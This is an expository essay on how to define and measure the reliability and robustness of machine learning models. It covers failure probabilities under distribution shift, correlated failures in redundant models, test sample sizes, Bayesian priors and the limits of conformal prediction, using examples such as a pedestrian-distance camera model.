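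For a program without memory, a mismatch between two distributions can change the failure probability by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of cases. The bound holds because the failure region is one such set. If the troublesome input makes up one in 10,000 of the customer's demands and the rest is unchanged, the failure probability rises by at most 0.0001. That would invalidate a claim of one failure in a million demands but would hardly affect the camera model's 0.38%. Ladkin and Littlewood's insistence that the distributions be identical is therefore reasonable for the safety software they have in mind but too strict for most learned models.

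The bound can be very loose. The city and the coast differ by 30 percentage points in their share of daytime images, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.3. But the failure probability changes by only about 0.02.

### From software to classifiers

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, adapted failure on demand to learned classifiers. They call their measure the probability of misclassification per random input and define it as

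λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

where Op(x) is the operational profile and I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. In the long run, λ is the share of independently drawn inputs on which the classifier fails. To estimate it, they divide the inputs into small cells and add up the failure rates of the cells, each weighted by its share of the profile. The day, night and fog calculation does the same with three very large cells.

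Dong and colleagues studied a test problem from the company Siemens Mobility in which a classifier labels points in a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. When they weighted every cell equally, the average failure rate was 0.30%. With weights from the estimated profile, it was 0.49%, so this classifier failed more where points were common. Both figures are well below the classifier's 1.8% error rate on test points, which suggests that the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

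### Inputs with more than one possible label

An operational profile is a distribution over inputs only. Dong and colleagues' I(x) likewise depends only on the input, so it assumes that each input has a single correct label. If the same email can be spam to one recipient and welcome to another, whether the filter gets it wrong depends on the label as well as the email.

The formula for the joint distribution doesn't assume that each input has one correct label. It replaces I(x), which is either 0 or 1, with r(x), which can be any value from 0 to 1. When each input does have one correct label, r(x) is always 0 or 1 and the two formulas agree.

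A model's failure probability can change even when the distribution of inputs stays the same. Suppose a certain blurred figure appears equally often in images from two districts. Near a school, 60% of these figures are children at 15 metres and the rest are adults at 25 metres. In a business district, only 10% are children. A model that answers "15 metres" fails on 40% of the figures near the school and 90% of those in the business district. If all the other images are the same too, the two districts have identical operational profiles, but the model has a different failure probability in each.

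Dong and colleagues have some evidence for their assumption. In the image datasets they rely on, images with different correct labels always differ by at least a minimum amount in their pixels, so a small enough neighbourhood around an image should contain only one correct label. This is plausible for clear photographs of distinct objects, but it can't hold when two scenes with different correct labels produce the same image. When they find conflicting labels within a cell, they count the classifier as failing on the whole cell. This is cautious, because it would give the blurred figures near the school a failure probability of 1 when the true probability is 0.4.

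An operational profile would work if each input included the pedestrian's actual height as well as the image, because each input would then have one correct distance. But the model isn't given the height, and a distribution over images and heights is effectively a joint distribution of images and labels.

### Can a deterministic model fail at random?

A trained network with fixed parameters normally gives the same answer to the same image. Some engineers object that its failures are therefore not random and that assigning them probabilities is a mistake.

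*Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter in Kästner's textbook on building software with machine learning, contrasts software with the steel axles of a train. Axles break largely independently of one another, so engineers can calculate how much safety a spare adds. Software fails every time it receives an input that triggers a bug. The chapter warns that reasoning about a model's mistakes as if they were random is "a dangerous path". Its example is a driverless train whose obstacle detector is 99.99% accurate but consistently fails to detect people in wheelchairs. Both can be true if, for example, one person in 10,000 uses a wheelchair and the detector never misses anyone else.

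The standard reply is that the randomness lies in which inputs arrive. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* explains this with an urn of black and white balls. Each ball is labelled with the number of an input, and inputs that occur more often have more balls. A ball is white if the program handles its input correctly and black if it doesn't. The program is deterministic, so a ball's colour never changes. The only random step is the draw, in which someone stirs the urn, takes out a ball, notes its colour and puts it back.

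The city would be an urn of 10,000 balls, 38 of them black, and the coast an urn with 236 black balls. Moving the car from the city to the coast changes the number of foggy balls but not the colour of any given ball. The urns can also represent noisy labels if each ball carries a label as well as an input. Two balls with the same image can then have different colours, because the same answer is right for one label and wrong for the other.

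This reply shows that a failure probability is meaningful for a deterministic model. But it assumes that inputs arrive at random, like balls drawn from a stirred urn, and Daniels and Tudor dispute that assumption with several examples.

A program's chance of success can depend on how often it has run before. For example, a program that adds 1 to a counter each time it runs, and fails when the counter overflows at 65,536, works 65,535 times in a row and then fails. The same problem can affect software that tracks a pedestrian from one image to the next, but not a network that processes one image at a time, because it keeps no such count. Ladkin and Littlewood deal with memory by treating the whole sequence of inputs between two resets as a single input. This makes the mathematics valid again but leaves far fewer cases to learn from, since an entire drive may then count as one.

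Another example is a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs without failure for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and fails the next day. Its failure probability is well defined, because it fails on one day in each four-year cycle of 1,461 days. An observer who sampled days at random from the cycle would estimate that probability correctly on average, but this observer watched 1,460 consecutive days that happened to exclude the bad one. The example is a good argument against trusting an unrepresentative record, such as street images recorded only from April to September, but it doesn't count against the definition.

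### Redundant copies and repeated inputs

The determinism objection is right about spare copies. If a car runs two copies of the camera model on the same image, both fail or neither does. The probability that both fail in the city is 0.38%, the same as for one copy. Multiplying 0.0038 by itself, as if the copies failed independently like train axles, would give about 0.0014%, which is too low by a factor of 263.

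Two different models are better than two copies of one model, but the benefit is smaller than it would be if they failed independently. According to *Planning for Mistakes*, models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes because they rely on the same misleading correlations. Littlewood and Strigini give another reason, which applies even if separate teams work in complete isolation. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version is evidence that the input is hard and that the other version will fail too.

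The pedestrian example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two models have the same failure rates by day, at night and in fog, and that their failures are independent within each condition. In the city, the probability that both fail on an image is

0.9 × 0.001² + 0.09 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.2² ≈ 0.00041

or 0.041%. That is about nine times better than one model but 28 times worse than full independence would give. Nearly all of the joint failures occur in fog. On the coast the same sum comes to 0.40%, so there the second model reduces failures only by a factor of about six. The benefit of redundancy depends on the distribution just as reliability does.

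Experiments with conventional software support the same conclusion. Daniels and Tudor describe a study by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs were individually very reliable but failed together substantially more often than expected. Hatton later analyzed the same data and still found that a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times better than a single version. Using different versions helped, but engineers couldn't calculate the benefit by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

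Repeated inputs, such as Pai's 12 near-identical images of one sign, cause a similar problem. If a car draws one image at random from the city's distribution and processes it 1,000 times, the expected number of failures is 3.8, the same as for 1,000 separately drawn images. But the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. The failure probability gives the right average in both cases but doesn't measure how the failures cluster.

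Clustered failures matter most to the people they affect. On the distribution restricted to the train's wheelchair users, the failure probability is 1, so the model will miss a commuter in a wheelchair every morning rather than once in 10,000 mornings. *Planning for Mistakes* concludes that designers should expect mistakes without trusting any forecast of their frequency. That is sensible advice for designing safeguards, but an engineer who has to meet a numerical safety limit still needs an estimate. The engineer can report failure probabilities for separate subpopulations along with the overall figure, but this will reveal the failures on wheelchair users only if someone has defined them as a subpopulation.

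## Where does reliability end and robustness begin?

The driverless train that overlooks people in wheelchairs could have this fault for two reasons. If its engineers filmed passengers at public stations, where wheelchair users occasionally appeared or could have appeared, the detector is unreliable. If they filmed their own staff on a closed test track, and none of the staff used a wheelchair, the detector lacks robustness. Another month of filming would supply some of the missing images at the stations but none at the test track.

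Heim and colleagues separate reliability from robustness to explain why models fail. But "outside the training distribution" can mean two things. A case may lie outside the support, the set of cases the distribution can produce. Or it may come from another process that produces the same cases in different proportions. From a single failure, engineers can only determine whether the case lies outside the support, since an image of a foggy street on the coast could also have come from the city. A change in proportions shows up only in the failure rate.

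### Four hard cases

Suppose one in 100,000 images from the recording process shows something like a man carrying a ladder across the road so that it hides most of his body. A training set of 100,000 independent images then has a 37% chance of containing no such scene, because (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37. The scene is in distribution even if the model never trained on one, because the process could have produced it, so a failure on it counts against the model's reliability. Recording more images would help slowly, since the engineers would need about 10 million to expect 100 such scenes. Staging the scene is quicker but changes the training distribution. The National Academies call for tools that use a written specification of the data to guide its collection, and acknowledge that designers find it hard to anticipate how novelty will enter the operating environment.

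When the engineers move the camera model from the city to the coast, its failure probability rises from 0.38% to 2.36%, although every coastal image may be one they could have recorded in the city. They can correct their estimate by reweighting the failure rates for day, night and fog. They can improve the model with more images of fog, which the old recording process already captures occasionally.

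The proportions of the labels can also change, as with the blurred figures near the school and in the business district. Grote and colleagues mention that the virus behind COVID-19 mutated until many of its initial symptoms lost their predictive value. Software that only checks whether symptoms resemble those in the training data would not detect this change.

A new lens can take a model outside the support of its training distribution even if every image looks normal. With the original focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.75 metres tall appears 140 pixels high at a distance of 12.5 metres. If the company doubles the focal length, the same adult appears 140 pixels high at 25 metres, and a model that estimates distance from height still predicts 12.5 metres. The training data contained similar images, but not with a label of 25 metres, because with the old lens that would have required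 a pedestrian 3.5 metres tall. The model now halves every distance, so if an error of more than 2 metres counts as a failure, it fails on everyone more than 4 metres away.

Shrinking each new image to half its size fixes this problem, apart from the narrower field of view, because it restores the old relation between height and distance. More driving with the old lens would not fix it. Some departures from the support have no such simple correction. In its tumour example, CSET treats images from other hospitals' sensors as near the training distribution and an unseen type of tumour as outside it. For the unseen type, CSET says the model should ideally detect that it can't perform well and flag the image.

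A deliberate perturbation is the hardest case to classify as a matter of reliability or robustness. An attacker who knows the model changes each pixel's brightness by one step, too little for a person to notice, and chooses the direction of every change so that the distance estimate is badly wrong. In principle, camera noise could make the same changes. If noise independently moved each of a million pixels up or down one step with equal probability, every pattern, harmful or harmless, would have a probability of 1 in 2^1,000,000. The chance that noise causes a failure is the total probability of all the patterns that cause one. If that total is tiny, noise will practically never cause a failure, while the attacker can cause one every time.

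The same reasoning applies to whole photographs. Any exact image is improbable, but noise gives almost every image a probability above zero, so strictly very little lies outside the support. Engineers therefore have to consider kinds of scene instead of exact images, and accept a probability cut-off. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes about 950 million a year, so it would need about a thousand years to record one scene of a kind with a probability of 10⁻¹² per image. Engineers can reasonably treat such a scene as outside the support, even though its probability isn't zero.

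Recording more data of the same kind won't protect a model against attacks. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, helps considerably, but *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) reports that no known method gives a full defense. Unlike the weather, an attacker also responds to the model, so replacing the model changes the attacks. The operating distribution therefore depends on the model f.

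An attack can change the correct label. If a spammer rewrites an advertisement until it is a harmless greeting, a filter that lets it through is right about the altered message but wrong about the original. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines separate losses, depending on whether the prediction should match the label of the original input or the altered one. It adds another loss for attackers who want a particular outcome. A loan applicant, for example, has no reason to tamper with an application that already deserves approval.

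### How far can the two failure probabilities differ?

Write P for the training distribution and Q for the operating distribution. In symbols, the total variation distance between them is:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets A

The failure region F is one of these sets, which gives the bound:

|Q(F) − P(F)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

A model's failure probability in use is therefore at most its failure probability on the training distribution plus the distance. With finitely many cases, the distance is half the sum of |P(x,y) − Q(x,y)| over all of them. The sum is halved because it counts each shift in probability twice, once for the cases that gain it and once for the cases that lose it.

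If the images within each condition are alike, the distance between the city and coast distributions is 0.30, and the bound allows a failure probability of up to 30.38% on the coast, far above the actual 2.36%. The bound would be exact for a model that failed on every image taken at night or in fog and no others, because it would fail on 10% of the city's images and 40% of the coast's.

Another bound is often tighter. If no case is more than K times as probable in operation as in training, adding up the cases in F gives Q(F) ≤ K · P(F). The highest ratio is for fog, which is ten times as common on the coast, so K is 10 and the coastal failure probability is at most 3.8%. This bound does not apply when the model meets cases outside the training distribution's support, because no finite K is large enough. The total variation bound still holds, but it is useless with the new lens because the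 distance is close to 1 and no failure probability can exceed 1.

Engineers can seldom use either bound, because they rarely know the two distributions. *Robustness quantification* notes that there is typically no way of knowing how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution. Samples are of limited help, because two sets of street photographs will almost never share an image, even if both come from the same street in the same week. Putting the observed frequencies into the formula then gives a distance of 1.

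Sorting the images into coarse groups avoids this problem but tends to understate the distance. For example, a comparison by day, night and fog shows a difference in how many images are foggy but not in how dense the fog is. An understated distance can't guarantee an upper limit on failures, and even the true distance would often be too large to help. To guarantee that a failure probability of one in 5,000 no more than doubles, the distance must be at most 0.0002. A change of 0.02 percentage points in the share of foggy images is enough to reach that limit.

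### The reliability of a single prediction

*Robustness quantification* measures how large a difference a prediction could withstand, instead of estimating the distance. In its example, a user of a classifier with 99% accuracy also wants to know whether the current prediction is among the 1% that are wrong. The method applies to classifiers that learn a joint distribution and predict the most probable class. It finds the smallest change to the learned distribution that would change the prediction, and treats the prediction as reliable if that change is large. In experiments, mainly with a simple classifier, naive Bayes, this measure still worked with small training sets and shifted data, while uncertainty measures did worse.

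A stable answer can still be wrong. Balcan and colleagues observe that a model with only one answer, such as a filter that calls everything spam, is perfectly stable. They call a learner "reliable" if it guarantees that a prediction is correct, given certain assumptions, and indicates when it can't. Suppose an email is spam if its number of links reaches some unknown threshold. The genuine emails in the training set have at most 3 links, and the spam has at least 8. Every threshold that fits these data gives the same answer for emails with up to 3 links or at least 8, so the learner can guarantee those answers, but not its answers for emails with 4 to 7. If an email has 12 links, "spam" is the right answer for the original message even if an attacker has added or removed up to four links, because the original must have had at least 8.

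The guarantee holds however common such emails are, but it assumes that a threshold rule is correct. If annotators mislabel 1% of emails, a simple version of this argument fails, although Balcan and colleagues extend their results to cases where no rule in the family fits perfectly.

Reliability in this sense is a property of a single prediction, whereas the camera model's 0.9962 is an average over a city. A driver can't use that average to decide whether to trust the current estimate. Nor can a company work out how many emails will receive a guarantee from the fact that one did. Buijsman, whose work Grote and colleagues discuss, takes a position in between, holding that an output can count as the result of a reliable process if the model does well over a range of circumstances similar to the present one.

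### Broader meanings of reliability and robustness

Corso and colleagues, the Stanford team that CSET funded, treat accuracy on the training distribution as one of five parts of reliability. The others are accuracy on shifted data, resistance to attack, the ability to flag inputs from outside the system's domain, and calibration (predictions made with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time). They score each part from 0 to 1 and average the scores.

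This is closer than the narrow definition to what buyers and regulators usually want from a reliable system. But a model's average score can rise while its performance on its training distribution falls. CSET reports that in the team's tests, starting from a pre-trained model, one already trained on a different task, raised the average score by more than 10% but slightly reduced performance on the training distribution. Publishing the five scores alongside their average would reveal such a loss.

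Other researchers also include robustness in reliability. Google Research's *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems* requires a reliable model to generalise to new scenarios, report its uncertainty accurately and adapt efficiently to new data. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts robustness as one dimension of reliability. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) classifies drift, a change in the data over time, as a reliability issue. This classification fits the standard definition the paper quotes, which refers to performance "under specified conditions" and doesn't mention training data.

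Robustness also has several meanings. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) lists good performance on other distributions, resistance to small perturbations, and, in statistics, the ability to handle outliers. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) also includes correct functioning with invalid inputs. For example, a model cannot infer the correct distance from a black frame produced by a blocked camera, so the system should report a fault instead of an estimate.

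Many authors define robustness as stability. Grote and colleagues summarise a framework in which Freiesleben and Grote call a model robust if its performance stays fairly stable under reasonable changes. *Machine Learning Robustness* (2024) adds that a claim of robustness is hard to assess without a specified range of changes, and that performance often only has to stay within some tolerance. A model can be robust in this sense and still fail often, for example on 30% of images in both the city and the coastal town.

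Pai traces robustness failures back to the description of the system's environment. If a model fails because of a small disturbance or an abnormal input, he argues, engineers have inadequately defined the operational design domain, a written statement of the conditions in which the system should work, and the distribution of inputs that goes with it. Aviation treats conventional software similarly, regarding a lack of robustness as a flaw in the requirements. Pai therefore wants engineers to include abnormal and extreme inputs from the start, and proposes splitting the generalisation error into two parts:

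R(f) = R_r(f) + R_g(f)

Here R_r(f) is the part due to robustness failures and R_g(f) is the rest. Pai leaves the details to future work, but his sign detector can illustrate the idea. The network may miss the sign in at most 12.4% of images. If dirt or glare affects 5% of images and the network misses the sign in 60% of those, these misses account for 3 of the 12.4 percentage points. The remaining 9.4 points are for the clean images, which make up 95% of the total, so the network may miss the sign in at most 9.9% of them.

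The split lets engineers use ordinary test metrics for both parts. It suits dirt and glare, since engineers can estimate how often they occur. It is less suitable for attacks, whose frequency depends on the attacker, and it can't account for conditions that nobody thought of. The split moves the boundary between reliability and robustness but doesn't remove it. Once engineers include glare in the distribution and collect training data to match, a failure in glare counts against reliability in the narrow sense.

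In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) draw a different distinction. They use "ensemble-reliability" for a system's disposition to produce adequate outputs consistently in its original context, and "use-reliability" for the same disposition in a new context. They base the distinction on drug development. They follow London and Kimmelman, who argue that a drug has a therapeutic effect only under particular conditions, such as a certain dose, schedule and group of patients. Clinical trials search for the best conditions and for the limits beyond which the drug is no longer useful.

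A hospital considering a model should be able to compare its own scanners, patients and staff with a record of the original ones, just as a doctor judges whether a patient resembles those for whom a drug worked. Ensemble-reliability is close to the narrow sense of reliability, although the evidence for it includes such things as well-functioning hardware. Use-reliability covers less than robustness, because the evidence for it extends only to contexts within the documented limits. A model may do well outside those limits, but the record provides no reason to expect that it will.

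### Why measure reliability on the training distribution?

A failure probability of 0.38% for one city is of little use to a buyer on the coast who may never drive there. Engineers normally judge the reliability of both pumps and programs under the conditions of use. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) equates the probability of forming a true belief from a model's output with the model's accuracy over "the relevant set of situations". For this buyer, those situations are coastal.

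The objection is right about what a seller should tell the buyer, but engineers improving the model also need to know why it fails. The coastal figure consists of the 0.38% the model already had in the city and 1.98 percentage points that came with the move. For the rival model with extra fog images, the figures are 0.41% and 0.57 points. The extra images did not improve reliability in the city but removed most of the increase on the coast. An engineer with only the coastal totals could tell that the rival was better, but not that its advantage was confined to the new conditions.

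To classify a single failure, it helps to ask whether more data from the same process could have prevented it. With more drives through the city, the model would eventually learn to handle ladders, but it would never learn to handle the longer lens. Failures on the ambiguous blurred figures are an exception. More data would not prevent them, but they still count against reliability because the figures belong to the training distribution.

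A model can also fail on one distribution because of something it learned from another. Grote and colleagues describe models that classify diseases using annotations in the margins of medical images. Such a model may be very reliable in the hospital that writes the annotations and fail in one that doesn't. The failures in the second hospital are by definition robustness failures, but a pattern in the training data causes them. Tests on the original distribution won't expose the problem, because the annotations still lead the model to the right answer there. Corso and colleagues' five measurements were nearly independent of one another, which is another reason not to infer robustness from reliability.

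All of this assumes that someone knows what the training process could have produced. If a company bought its images without any record of the lens, the season or the selection rule, its engineers often can't tell whether a particular failure lies outside the support. With labelled samples from both distributions, they can still estimate the failure rates P(F) and Q(F) and subtract one from the other, without describing either distribution. They learn from the difference how much the failure rate changed, but not whether the lens or the weather was responsible, so they can't tell which remedy to try. The difference may even be close to zero because two changes cancel out, for example if the new lens causes more failures and clearer weather causes fewer.

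A review by Jakubik and colleagues, discussed in *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025), lists missing documentation among the common defects of training data. The review also attributes many failures of deployed systems to how people collected and curated the data. Without documentation, we often have to guess whether a particular failure is one of reliability or of robustness. A failure rate measured where the company intends to use the model is then more useful than either label.

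## How much can testing show without an understanding of the distribution?

A pollster can estimate support for a candidate by questioning 1,000 random voters, without knowing why they vote as they do. If engineers can similarly measure a model's failure rate without describing the distribution, there seems to be little reason to study the distribution.

The mathematics supports this objection to a surprising extent. Suppose a case drawn from a distribution P falls in the failure region F with probability p. If engineers draw n cases independently, the chance of seeing any given number of failures depends only on n and p, not on whether the cases are emails or street scenes, or how many kinds of weather they include.

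### A test without failures

The probability that the model succeeds on all n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such a result would be a remarkable stroke of luck. Statisticians often draw the line at a chance of 5%, which gives the equation

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 30,000 cases without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 3/30,000, or one in 10,000.

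As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95% confidence here means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a test of this length would have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. Grote and colleagues add that such a guarantee applies only before the sample is drawn, since any particular sample may be unrepresentative.

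If the model fails during the test, engineers need more cases for the same claim. The binomial formula gives these approximate numbers at 95% confidence:

| Claimed limit on the failure probability | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 23,700 | 31,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

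The second row is the safety objective for missed "No Entry" signs, so 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign would support it. Engineers have to choose the column before they start testing. If they plan for 30,000 cases but extend the test to 47,400 if one failure appears, a model with a failure probability of exactly one in 10,000 has two chances to pass. It then passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

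These bounds treat the model as a black box, which is a considerable advantage with neural networks. Grote and colleagues explain that learning theory can also derive guarantees from the training data, but only if engineers search a family of functions of limited richness. The theory offers no interesting guarantee for the unrestricted families common in deep learning, but a held-out test works equally well for them.

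### Hoeffding's inequality

For a model that fails fairly often, engineers may prefer to bound the difference between the failure rate in the test, p̂, and the true failure probability, p. Hoeffding's inequality does this for any tolerance t:

P( |p̂ − p| > t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

It holds for the average of any quantity that stays between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution. If α is the largest acceptable chance that the difference exceeds t, the number of cases must satisfy

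n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2t²)

Pai uses this formula for his sign detector. He sets the tolerance at 0.012, half the gap between the highest tolerable miss rate, 0.124, and the 0.1 required in testing. With α at one in 1,000, the formula gives 7.6 / 0.000288, or 26,393 independent images. He notes that this figure is pessimistic and that a normal approximation would need fewer images. For a miss rate of 0.1, the approximation would need about 6,800.

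Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to rare failures. Using it to estimate a failure rate to within 0.0001 at 95% confidence would require about 184 million cases, although 30,000 cases without a failure are enough to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is at most 0.0001. The inequality requires so many cases because it holds for any failure rate, including one half, where the number of failures varies most from sample to sample. That number varies much less when failures are rare.

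The failure threshold is useful here because it makes the loss on each case either 0 or 1. If errors have no upper limit, rare ones can raise the mean substantially without appearing in a test. For example, if a financial model makes an error of a million euros in one forecast in a million, these errors add one euro to the mean, but a test of 30,000 forecasts has a 97% chance of including none of them. To bound the mean, engineers would have to know something about the largest errors the distribution can produce.

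### Very low failure rates

The number of test cases needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure probability, so testing becomes impractical for the strictest requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so the expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such systems.

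Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at the required rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much higher rate for each would be hard to accept.

Road safety poses a similar problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the zero-failure formula to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the human death rate in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the study. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths.

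Under the same formula, claims about more frequent events take far fewer miles to test. A few million miles are enough for reported injuries, which occur about 70 times as often as deaths.

A model that processes separate cases is also easier to test than an aircraft. Butler and Finelli found that an extremely low failure rate can be tested if a system receives inputs rarely in service but quickly in testing. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing would take 16 days. A computer that processes 1,000 images a second would get through 3 million in 50 minutes. Labeling those images by hand, at 10 seconds each, would take more than 8,000 hours. Butler and Finelli likewise warned that checking whether an output is right often takes much longer than producing it.

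Fixing the failures and extrapolating the improvement doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system whose engineers corrected each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The most frequent faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and correcting it improves the system less. Retraining a learned model may also change its answers everywhere. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the test evidence to come from the same software version, so strictly every retrained model needs its own 30,000 cases.

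### Adding prior evidence

Assessors seldom know nothing about a system before testing it. In Bayesian statistics, they express what they believe about the failure rate as a probability distribution, the prior, and update it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini show how much the prior has to contribute. For an observer who starts in complete ignorance and watches a program run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is

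t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for t₀ hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. An observer who wants even odds that it will last a billion hours must first watch it run for a billion. If the observer wants even odds on a million hours but can test for only a thousand, most of the confidence must come from what the observer believed before testing.

A good record with earlier products gives only modest support for believing that the next one will meet its requirement. If a development method has produced ten products and all of them met the requirement, an observer who started out knowing nothing about the method should put the chance that the next one will too at 11/12.

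With few or no failures, the result is also very sensitive to the exact shape of the prior, which assessors can rarely justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a statement they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the method then finds the prior consistent with that statement that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

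Write θ for the assessor's initial confidence that the failure probability is at most g, and b for the limit the assessor wants to claim. For a test of n cases without a failure, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on the value g and the rest just above b. By Bayes' rule, the confidence that the failure probability is at most b is then

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ ]

Suppose g is 10⁻⁵ and b is 10⁻⁴. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs about 8,300 cases to reach 95%, far fewer than 30,000. One who starts at 50% needs 32,700, and one who starts at 10% needs 57,100. Prior evidence therefore reduces the number of cases needed only if it is already strong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* similarly concludes that high initial confidence could reduce road testing to a feasible amount.

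If testing produces a failure, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at p = 0, which the assessor's statement allows. The failure proves that p is not zero, so all the remaining probability lies above the limit. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) identifies priors for which no amount of later success can make up for any failure. An assessor who can also justify a lower limit on p avoids this problem. With a lower limit of 10⁻⁶, the assessor who started at 90% needs about 54,000 cases if one of them is a failure, more than six times as many as if there are no failures.

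The prior evidence may come from a description of the distribution. Dong and colleagues propose deriving it from the operational profile and from checks of how the classifier behaves around individual inputs. This weakens the objection for very low failure rates, because testing alone can't support such a claim and some of the evidence must come from knowledge of the inputs.

### Rare conditions within a good average

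Testing is feasible for failure probabilities around one in 10,000, but the result is an average over all cases. If fog makes up 1% of the cases, a random test of 30,000 images contains about 300 taken in fog. If the model succeeds on all 30,000, the zero-failure bound for fog is 3/300, or 1%, which is a hundred times weaker than the overall bound of 3/30,000. If a company moves the model to the coast, where fog makes up 10% of the images, it could see one failure in 1,000 images even if coastal fog is no denser.

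The bound is weaker still for smaller groups. The driverless train's obstacle detector, which misses only the one person in 10,000 who uses a wheelchair, would meet a limit of one miss in 10,000. A random test of 30,000 people includes three wheelchair users on average and has a 5% chance of including none. A test with no misses is therefore weak evidence that the detector can recognize wheelchair users at all.

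Random testing would need about 3 million images, 30,000 of them foggy, to establish a limit of one in 10,000 on the failure rate in fog. Collecting 30,000 foggy images directly takes much less work, but someone has to think of fog first. Once the groups are named, engineers can test many of them together without loosening the bounds much. With 100 groups, they can allow each bound a 0.05% chance of being wrong instead of 5%, which keeps the chance that any bound is wrong at no more than 5%. The bound for each group rises from 3/n to 7.6/n, where n is the number of test cases in that group. Engineers must choose the groups before looking at the failures, because almost any set of failures has something in common.

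### Error bars that hold on average

Conformal prediction applies the same idea to error bars. In the simplest form, engineers keep a calibration set of cases out of training and record the model's error on each. With 999 calibration images, they take the 950th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 metres, they attach a range of plus or minus 1.8 metres to every future estimate.

The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same distribution as the 999 others and independently of them, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the 950 smallest is therefore at least 95%. This is true for any distribution and any model, although a bad model will have wide error bars. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With one particular set of 999 images, the error bars will typically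 contain between 93.6% and 96.4% of future labels.

It is also an average over inputs. Error bars that contain the label in 96% of clear images and in none of the foggy ones still achieve 95% overall if fog makes up 1% of the images. A driver in fog would want the guarantee to hold for the image in front of the car:

P( label within the error bars | X = x ) ≥ 0.95, for practically every x

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can usefully guarantee, for every distribution, that its error bars will contain the true value with a chosen probability at each individual input. When inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee would produce error bars of infinite expected length at almost every input.

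No finite sample can rule out a tiny exception. An image and its near-duplicates can form a set so small that it contains none of the calibration images. In one possible distribution these images have labels near 20 metres, and in another they have labels near 500 metres. The two distributions would almost always produce the same calibration data, so the method has to give the same error bars in both cases, and the bars must contain both labels. The same argument applies to every other distance, so the bars must contain those too. The difficulty remains for digital images, which are not strictly continuous, because a calibration set will practically never contain a given exact image. The same reasoning rules out a useful upper limit on r(x), the failure probability at a single input, without some assumption that similar images have similar labels.

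*The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Barber, Candès, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) examines a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group of inputs that makes up at least some minimum share of the distribution, such as 1%. A crude way to meet it is to make the error bars wide enough to miss the label in at most 0.05% of all cases. Even if every miss fell in a single group that makes up 1% of the distribution, that group's miss rate would be only 5%. The paper proves that no method can do substantially better if it has to protect every conceivable group of that size. The error bars therefore have to be wide enough for about 99.95% of cases, even in clear daylight.

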